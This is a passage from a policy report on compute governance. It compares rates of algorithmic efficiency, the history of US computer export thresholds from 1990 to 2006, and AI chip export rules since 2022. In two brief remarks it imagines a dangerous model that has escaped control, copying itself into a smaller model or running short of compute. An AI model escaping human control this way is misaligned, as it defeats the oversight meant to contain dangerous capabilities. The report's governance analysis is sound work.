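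Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6x estimate, objected in the discussion under the post. He suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, and such models are easy to match with much less compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B five months after Llama's release with an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of about 300x a year, compared with 6x for GPT-4 and Gemma.

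MIRI reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah accepted that the models were not the main cause, although he thought that was a large drop in the average from removing two models.

His other objections are stronger. The results for individual capability levels ranged from about 2x a year to about 30,000x, which suggests the method is unreliable. MIRI agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but noted that almost every level gave more than 3x. Shah also thought the method overstates progress, because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions increasingly leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which, like Qwen3, need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. Another commenter noted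 that many of the index's scores for older models are estimates of unclear origin. MIRI answered that using only models released since July 2024 gives similar results.

The gap between the two sides is smaller than the gap between their headline numbers. Shah agreed that 3x a year is too low for catching up. Both forecast how much less compute it would take in September 2026 to train a model as good as one that DeepSeek had released a year earlier. MIRI expected a reduction of about 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. Shah expected about 13x, though he thought that even this measure would exaggerate the true rate. Ho and colleagues had also tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10x, which they considered unreliable. A rate of roughly 10x to 20x a year therefore seems reasonable for catching up on benchmark scores, and the rate for real work is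 probably lower.

The fast rate also depends on copying a model that already has the capability. If governments stopped everyone from training a model with some dangerous capability, there would be none to copy, and the slower rates would be a better guide. If such a model has already escaped, it can supply the training data for a smaller version of itself.

### The price of running a model at a fixed level

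Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give the most careful estimate of how fast running costs fall, in *The Price of Progress*. They used the Internet Archive to recover price lists for April 2024 to October 2025, then multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on offer. Their main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on competition mathematics. On a benchmark of software repairs they had only 21 prices, too few to establish that there had been any progress.

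Earlier work at Epoch AI found that the price per token was falling by 10x to 1,000x a year. Those figures miss the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues' study also starts later, so it leaves out any steep price cuts from the market's first year.

Prices fall because of better hardware, better algorithms and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any cloud company can offer these models, so competition should already keep their prices close to cost. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year for algorithms. If the total fall is 5x to 10x a year and algorithms account for 3x, hardware and competition together account for about 1.7x to 3.3x. With hardware improving by 40 per cent a year, competition would contribute roughly 1.2x to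 2.4x.

The rate depends on the level of performance. The price of reaching the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31x a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7x. A capability probably gets cheaper fastest soon after it first appears, when there is most waste to remove, but it can be very expensive at first. The cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed level or rose during the study, because newer models are larger and write more. With some models, the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars. An escaped model that needed that much compute for its most dangerous work would be short of it for a while, even if simpler work took little compute.

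### How long before anyone can run it

The lag between a capability's first appearance and its arrival on cheap hardware reflects all these trends together. Epoch AI measured this lag in 2025 for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. It found that the best open-weight models that fit on one card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Whether a model fits on the card depends mainly on the card's memory, which is 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch assumed that parameters stored in roughly 4 bits take 0.54 bytes each, so 40 billion parameters need about 20 gibibytes. The model's record of the current conversation takes another 6.6 gibibytes for about 8,000 tokens of text, and other software takes about 2, so 40 billion parameters is close to the limit. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens, and at that length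 the record grows to 15 gibibytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote on which of two answers is better) | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this suspicion, since LM Arena has no fixed list of questions to prepare for. In July 2025, an updated Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, but LM Arena's voters still preferred o1.

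Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when they don't have to run on a single gaming card. Using data up to October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index by three months on average, or about 7 points. Epoch had earlier estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months. The gap varies by release. Llama 3.1 405B came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-4o two months after GPT-4o came out, while DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 was still a point behind o1 after five months.

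The largest open models need much more hardware than a gaming card. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI puts the weights of the top ones at around a terabyte, which would fill the memory of more than thirty RTX 5090s, still a small cluster. The three-month lag also depends on companies' choices. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, it would grow even as algorithms kept improving.

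### Algorithms matter more than chips

The estimates measure different things, so the right one depends on who is trying to get the compute and what for.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with model size and data fixed | 1.6x |
| Ho, 2024 | Pre-training to a given quality of text prediction | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given capability, without distillation | 6x (1x to 50x) |
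| MIRI | Training to a capability that another model already has | 16x to 60x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running at a given benchmark score, algorithms only | 3x |

Even a rate near the bottom of this table outweighs progress in hardware. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 3x a year and price-performance by 49 per cent, as in Epoch's measure of recent AI chips. The cost of a fixed capability then falls by a factor of 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5, each year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $22 million in a year. Better chips alone would cut it to $67 million, and better algorithms alone to $33 million. After five years, chips would have cut the cost by a factor of about 7 and algorithms by a factor of 243. The two would contribute almost equally only if algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.6x a year.

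Export controls therefore act on the slower of the two trends. Better algorithms also weaken a legal limit set in FLOP. They reduce the number of operations a model needs, which cheaper chips don't, so a limit that once covered every dangerous model will later miss some. Barnett points out that governments would have to keep lowering such a limit and watching smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

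## How computer export thresholds were overtaken, 1990 to 2006

A limit on hardware exports has to rise over time, unlike a limit on training runs, which has to fall. Export limits have to rise because office computers eventually reach speeds that once required a supercomputer. The United States raised its export limits on general-purpose computers seven times between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 it stopped using the unit in which it had set them.

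A performance threshold is a computer speed written into the export rules. A company can usually ship a computer below the threshold without permission. Above it, the company needs a licence, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions on where the buyer keeps the machine and how the buyer uses it. A threshold is easy to apply because the exporter can calculate a computer's speed from its specifications with simple arithmetic. But unless the threshold is raised, ordinary servers eventually exceed it, followed by desktop computers.

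The American limit was already close to that last stage in 1991, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). Officials treated any machine that could reach 100 million FLOP/s as a supercomputer, and experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would then grow from a few hundred to tens of thousands, which the subpanel thought no agency could handle. A Sun Microsystems workstation cost about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985, and a newer model cost less than $750 in 1990. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 68 per cent a year, compared with about 40 per cent for AI chips in recent years.

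The subpanel sorted products by how easily a government could keep track of them. Supercomputers were suitable for strict control, because manufacturers built only tens or hundreds of each, the machines were large and heavy, and buyers depended on the manufacturer for years of support. The subpanel listed eight signs that a product was instead a commodity, including production of at least a million units, a price under $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre, and it considered any product with six of the eight impossible to control.

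### MTOPS and the four country tiers

From the early 1990s until 2006, the rules gave speeds in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that then handled export licences, explains how to calculate it:

1. Work out how many operations each processor can perform per second.
2. Adjust the result for the length of the numbers it works on.
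3. If the computer has several processors, combine their scores into one.

The speed is "theoretical" because it is calculated from the design rather than measured in a test. The calculation, like the one for today's TPP, gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

The same rule raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, a figure the United States had agreed with Japan, the other main manufacturer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that the United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not go above 1,500.

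In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers for computer exports. Defense Department officials placed each country according to its weapons programmes, its own export controls, its relations with the United States and similar criteria. The country counts below come from *High Performance Computers* (1999), by the United States House select committee that investigated transfers of American technology to China. It is usually called the Cox Committee, after its chairman, Christopher Cox.

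| Tier | Countries in 1996 | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, above 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer |

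Most of the later argument was about Tier 3. Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian, which was difficult in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the army. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the new policy in *Export Controls* (1998) and reported that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

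The Tier 4 limit stayed at 6 MTOPS throughout, about the speed of Intel's 386, a processor from 1985. By 2001 the Commerce Department was approving individual licences to sell low-end machines to civilian buyers in Syria.

### The Stanford study and its critics

The 7,000 MTOPS figure came from *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned it. The study developed the idea of controllability used by the 1991 subpanel, which Goodman had chaired.

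By the study's reasoning, a threshold makes sense only if it meets two conditions. It has to be above the speed of machines that the government can no longer keep track of, because a lower threshold burdens sellers without stopping buyers. It also has to be below the speed that sensitive military work needs, because otherwise buyers can do that work on machines that require no licence. If the machines that the government can't keep track of become fast enough for sensitive work, no threshold can meet both conditions.

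To find the lower bound, the Stanford researchers considered six properties of a computer:

- its speed;
- how easily the owner can upgrade it;
- its size;
- how many units the manufacturer sells;
- whether it sells them directly or through dealers;
- the price of the cheapest version.

They called a machine uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They thought a model reached this point about two years after it went on sale, when its first owners were replacing it and the manufacturer no longer knew where the old machines went. They estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable in 1995 and expected that level to reach 7,000 by 1997.

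For the upper bound, they found that many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS and many others at 10,000 or more, so the range for a useful threshold was already narrow. The Cox Committee's count was similar. Of 192 Defense Department applications, 85 ran on computers below 7,000 MTOPS, 8 between 7,000 and 10,000, and 99 above 10,000. A threshold of 7,000 could therefore protect slightly more than half of them.

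The upper bound is less firm than it looks, because these numbers describe the machines American laboratories used, which were often faster than the work required. Defense officials later told GAO that researchers use the most powerful computer they have. Someone with a slower computer can usually run the same program for longer or in less detail.

GAO mainly criticized the lower bound. It found that the researchers had collected information from computer companies but offered no empirical evidence that machines at 4,000 or 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. They argued that the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable but never estimated it. Their criteria were also vague. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess how countries such as China could use the computers for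 military purposes, but did not. Its principal author told GAO that the government had too little data.

The Cox Committee reported the same criticisms and found that a second study behind the policy, by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), was no better documented. IDA had convened a group of experts, cited four articles, and kept no other record of the evidence. The government also set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, which made little sense if machines of 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen that limit.

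GAO found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Tier 3 countries from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This does not prove the Stanford estimate wrong, because the Stanford study was mostly about American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales. Later figures suggest that the study's forecast was somewhat early. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary computer with two processors came close to 7,000. The study had expected machines of that speed to be widely available three years earlier.

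### Seven revisions in eight years

The administration next raised the Tier 3 limits in July 1999, and promised to review them every six months from then on.

| Date | New limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS for a supercomputer, up from 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Slower machines thought uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Rapid progress in the computer industry |
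| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000, in force by October | Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000; Tiers 1 and 2 merged, with no limit | Progress, mass-market sales and foreign supply |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected in early 2002 |
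| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | MTOPS could not separate ordinary machines from specialised ones |

The separate limit for military buyers ended in 2000. It had rested on the belief that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) explained that this was no longer true, because the necessary processors, circuit boards and operating systems were on sale worldwide.

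By 2000, officials were setting limits based on what manufacturers expected to sell in the following months. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the industry expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. Military needs had little influence. By law, the president's report to Congress had to cover every significant military use of computers up to the new level. The earlier research for the Commerce and Defense Departments listed 172 such uses, but the report mentioned 22.

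Some numbers in the rules stayed the same only because officials overlooked them. One section contained a figure of 500 MTOPS for exports to countries that support terrorism. Officials raised the main limits several times, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) admitted that they repeatedly missed this one.

### Almost sevenfold in fifteen months

In 2002 GAO wrote that the threshold had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993. That figure comes from comparing 195 MTOPS, the old worldwide definition of a supercomputer, with 190,000 MTOPS, the limit for one group of countries. A fairer comparison would use the same group of countries and the same type of buyer for both dates.

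For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit went from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 28,000 in October 2000. That is a fourfold rise in four and three-quarter years, or about 34 per cent a year. The limit then rose to 190,000 by January 2002:

190,000 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 6.8

This took just under fifteen months, so the limit was growing almost fivefold a year. If it had grown by 40 per cent a year, like the price-performance of today's AI chips, it would have reached only about 42,000.

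Faster chips explain a small part of the difference. The machines that officials had in mind for the limit of 28,000 had eight processors and a total speed of 26,000 MTOPS, or about 3,250 per processor. The machines behind the limit of 190,000 had 32 Intel Itanium processors, at about 5,900 each. So each processor was about 1.8 times as fast, and each computer had four times as many of them. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 7.3, close to the rise in the limit. (The calculation is approximate, because the MTOPS formula does not simply add processors together.)

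Manufacturers and buyers can both increase computing power by adding processors, without waiting for a better chip. By 2000 universities were building clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. This was two and a half times the export limit at the time, though each computer in a cluster could be far below the limit. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. It published a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

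Clusters were less useful than their MTOPS ratings suggested, because processors that share work have to wait for data from one another. IDA's experts had estimated in the mid-1990s that a user would need to link machines with a total of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS to match a single 20,000-MTOPS computer. This would work only for certain problems and would take six months to a year of programming. If the same discount applied to the Livermore figure of 70,000 MTOPS, the best clusters were equivalent to a single machine of roughly 17,500 to 35,000 MTOPS, which was close to the limit of 28,000. Clusters were also harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

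### What auditors found in 2002

The administration justified the limit of 190,000 by claiming that ten companies would sell 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. A market research firm found that no company had shipped one in the first quarter of 2002.

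The information had come from the industry. A group of computer manufacturers had written to ask for a higher limit, and its representatives told officials that these servers would soon flood the market. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for a formal study.

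The decision to raise the limit was therefore premature at best. There were also few sales at stake. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year.

The United States also acted without its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The group's threshold remained at 28,000 MTOPS. After January 2002, American companies faced looser rules than their foreign competitors, so the usual objection to strict controls, that foreign companies will take the sales, did not apply.

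The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings and insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but defended the decision. It argued that nobody could control high-performance computing effectively any longer because countries could link smaller computers together. However, a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance computer.

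GAO's emphasis had also changed. In 2000 it had called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters, and in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give them machines they had struggled to build themselves. Both can be true, because clusters made it easy to get around a limit on single machines for some work, but a ready-made machine still saved the buyer time and effort.

By 2002 the upper bound in the Stanford framework had largely disappeared. According to Defense Department figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the department's needs. Officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. Very demanding simulations were the main work that still needed computers above the limit. The Cox Committee reported that a complete three-dimensional model of a nuclear explosion, which a country needs to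 make major changes to its warheads without testing them, requires at least a million MTOPS.

### Waiting periods and automatic adjustment

Congress had tried to slow these changes. A defence law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Other departments then had ten days to object. The president could raise this notification level only after sending Congress a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting 180 days.

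The events of 2000 and 2001 show how badly the congressional waiting period suited the pace of the industry. In August 2000, the president told Congress that the notification level would rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. Congress had six months to consider the change, so it took effect only on 26 February 2001. By then the administration had already announced a level of 85,000, and Congress had shortened the waiting period to 60 days. The newer level took effect on 20 March, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), so the 28,000 level was in force for about three weeks.

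The 1991 subpanel had proposed to avoid this problem by controlling a certain percentage of the most powerful computers, as measured by standard tests, rather than using a fixed speed limit. The limit would rise automatically as computers improved, and officials could concentrate on the few machines at the top. The subpanel also proposed that controls on a product should expire after a period that depended on its price, unless an agency objected. Controls would last ten years for a computer that cost $1 million or more, and two years for one that cost $4,000 or less.

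Indexing the limit to the market would keep the number of controlled machines manageable and spare officials from relying on manufacturers' forecasts. But the limit would not reflect what a buyer can do with the computer. That suits a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival. It does not prevent a particular use, such as simulating a certain weapon, because an indexed limit will rise past the speed that use requires, just as a limit adjusted by hand will. The expiry dates have the same weakness, although agencies could object to them.

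### A new unit in 2006

Many specialists wanted to abandon MTOPS well before 2006. GAO pointed out in 2000 that the measure depended mainly on clock speed and ignored how long processors waited for memory and how well they communicated with each other. Experts had already found in 1997 that a machine's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

The replacement, which the Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2005, is called adjusted peak performance. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives the result in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion FLOP/s. The weight depends on the type of processor:

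adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, were common in specialised supercomputers and did better than ordinary processors on many scientific problems. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, set the American limit at 0.75 WT. An ordinary computer or cluster reaches this limit at 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. A buyer could therefore get three times as much raw speed without a licence by choosing ordinary processors.

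With this change, the bureau tried to return to the kind of machine that a government can control. It wanted to concentrate on expensive systems that manufacturers built to order, and to stop licensing equipment that anyone could assemble. It pointed to clusters in China, built from ordinary parts, that had made the list of the 500 fastest computers. The limit for an ordinary machine was less than a thirtieth of the speed of IBM's record holder, which ran at 92 teraflops in January 2005.

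A limit set in weighted teraflops still becomes outdated as 64-bit speeds rise. The unit also excludes calculations in the shorter number formats used in AI, which total processing performance (TPP) includes.

### Whether the controls failed or bought time

This history can be read as a failure of the controls. The government kept raising its limits to match what was already on sale or soon would be, so it rarely stopped anyone from buying a computer. In the 2001 fiscal year it approved 32 licences for high-performance computers, worth $96.9 million, and refused one, worth $767,000. It returned another 39 applications, mostly because the exporter didn't need a licence. The single refusal probably understates the effect of the controls, since companies may not apply when they expect to be refused, but the system does not appear to have been strict.

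Enforcement after a sale was weak as well. American officials could visit a computer to check that it was where the buyer had said it would be, but they couldn't tell from a visit how the buyer used it. China allowed no visits until 1998 and afterwards decided when they took place. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 checks outstanding.

Much military work also needed less computing power than the controls assumed. American engineers used a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer to design the F-22 fighter. The Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that a country building its first, simple nuclear weapons could manage with personal computers. Export limits could not have blocked access to those computers without also restricting normal trade in office equipment.

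Other evidence suggests that the controls did delay some buyers. Between 1994 and 1998, the government licensed only 23 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for China. The 1996 rules then let civilian buyers there purchase computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Exports in that range rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997, with another 434 due in the first nine months of 1998. Some of this growth must have come from falling prices and a growing Chinese economy. But most of these computers were below 4,000 MTOPS, a speed the Stanford researchers had considered uncontrollable. If Chinese buyers could easily have obtained such computers secretly, they would have had less reason to buy so many openly once the rules allowed it.

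The Russian case supports the same conclusion. The weapons laboratory broke the law to get its computers only after the United States had repeatedly refused to approve sales for nuclear purposes. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a civilian computing centre. The purchase shows that the laboratory could evade the controls, but also that it had no equally good legal alternative.

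The Cold War embargo gives more support to the second reading, though it is hard to interpret. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. McLoughlin and Fergusson partly credit CoCom for the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology that became apparent after the bloc collapsed. The 1991 subpanel reported that the Soviet industry could no longer make the components it needed to copy Western computers. Central planning would have held the industry back in any case, so nobody can say how much of the gap the embargo caused. But CoCom had two advantages that the later controls lacked. Its members could block one another's exports, and its target was a largely closed economy with few other suppliers.

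The 7,000-MTOPS limit gives a rough idea of how long a threshold can last. The government introduced it in January 1996 and dropped it within about four years. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Even if the government had kept the limit and enforced it perfectly on larger machines, anyone could have bought that speed in a shop about eight years after the limit began. A buyer able to build a cluster could have reached it sooner.

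Those years would have slowed military work more than prevented it. The experts at IDA thought that a user without enough computing power would run a program for longer or accept a coarser result. But the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, found in a 2001 report that faster computers shorten the time from a weapon's design to its full-scale test. It judged that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers. Under the limits announced in 1999, the United States let civilian buyers in China have machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS, and the 2000 limits gave military buyers access to the same range.

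No one knows how much total delay the controls caused, because the government never tried to measure it. In 1998 GAO recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern used these computers, at what speeds, and what danger this posed to the United States. In August 2002, after the limit for those countries had risen from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, the department still had not done so.

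## Thresholds for AI chips since 2022

The United States has kept raising the export limit that it set in weighted teraflops (WT) in 2006. The limit started at 0.75 WT, and by October 2023 it was 29 WT and about to become 70 WT, according to a comment that officials answer in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A rise to 70 WT means growth of about 29 per cent a year since 2006.

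BIS set a separate limit for AI chips in October 2022, equal to a TPP of 4,800, and has never raised it, although Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, exceeds it almost twelvefold. Officials mostly added restrictions for the first few years, and did not make it easier to sell China chips well above the limit until January 2026.

### How the rules measure a chip

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and the rules count it as two operations:

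TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length of the numbers

The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the highest value counts when a chip's TPP differs between number formats. TPP excludes the extra speed from sparsity.

The second measure, which BIS added in 2023, is

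performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The H100's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Like MTOPS, both numbers come from a chip's design rather than a test.

### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on the scale BIS later named TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing their results. The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

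ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the new control covered only China and came with a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a good reason to grant it. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In the 1990s the United States had set separate limits for civilian and military buyers. This time BIS restricted both, arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made them hard to tell apart.

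BIS also acted much faster than Congress had allowed in the 1990s. Some companies asked for more time between a rule's announcement and its start. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these versions had basically the same processors as the originals but slower links between chips. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with the same TPP as the H100, then Nvidia's best.

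Programmers can partly compensate for slow links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, and it rearranged the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other. BIS also wrote in 2023 that chips that the first rule didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

The 2022 rule also covered whole machines, one answer to the clusters that had made the controls of the 1990s ineffective. Exporters needed a licence for parts they knew were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion FLOP/s) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,200 cubic metres. One commenter objected that an owner could start below the limit and quietly add parts later. BIS replied that it would publish the names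 of more supercomputer operators and that sellers should look for warning signs.

### Performance density replaces link speed

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. With this change alone, a company could have avoided the limit by selling more, smaller chips. Four chips that each had a quarter of the H100's circuits would have a TPP of about 3,960 each, and together they would match an H100. To prevent this, BIS added a performance density limit of 5.92. Each small chip would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, which is far above that limit.

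| Group | TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice to BIS |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice to BIS |

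BIS created the second group for chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a law firm's summary on Mondaq, calls this group a "gray zone" because BIS might restrict such chips later. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China to more than 40 countries, because companies had been moving chips through third countries and running data centres abroad.

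Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370 (the limit is 2,400), and its density is about 2.9 (the limit is 3.2). The density is low because the H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its computing ability switched off. Buyers therefore pay for a lot of silicon they cannot use, which helps explain why the H20 offers so little performance per dollar.

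The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100. Because memory limits how fast a chip can generate a single answer, the H20 is much better at running models than would be expected from its TPP alone.

### Gaming cards reach the limit

A fixed limit eventually covers products that nobody had in mind when it was set. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285. The first rule did not cover it, because gaming cards have links far slower than the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS removed the link-speed condition a year later, which brought the card under the controls.

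Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090 D for China in December 2023. It has 14,592 general-purpose cores (small arithmetic units) where the original has 16,384, and its TPP falls in proportion:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,707

Both cards have a density above 5.92, but BIS applies the density limits to a chip below 4,800 only if its maker designs or markets it for data centres.

The next generation's top card, the RTX 5090 (January 2025), has a TPP of about 6,700, and its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has about 4,750. Because the limit had not changed, the best gaming card in China gained almost nothing, while the best one elsewhere became about 27 per cent faster. The next model down, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach the limit.

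This is an early stage of what happened to MTOPS. Only the most expensive gaming card is above the limit so far, and Nvidia can still make a slightly slower version for China. If BIS keeps the limit for another decade, it may have to license or exempt ordinary gaming computers. An exemption would be risky, because somebody who can't get data-centre chips may be able to use many gaming cards instead.

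### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

By 2024 a limit on finished chips was no longer enough, because Chinese companies such as Huawei were designing their own. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the December 2024 rule that added HBM to the control list. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this generally allows HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricts everything newer. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt, and the limits on the processor apply instead.

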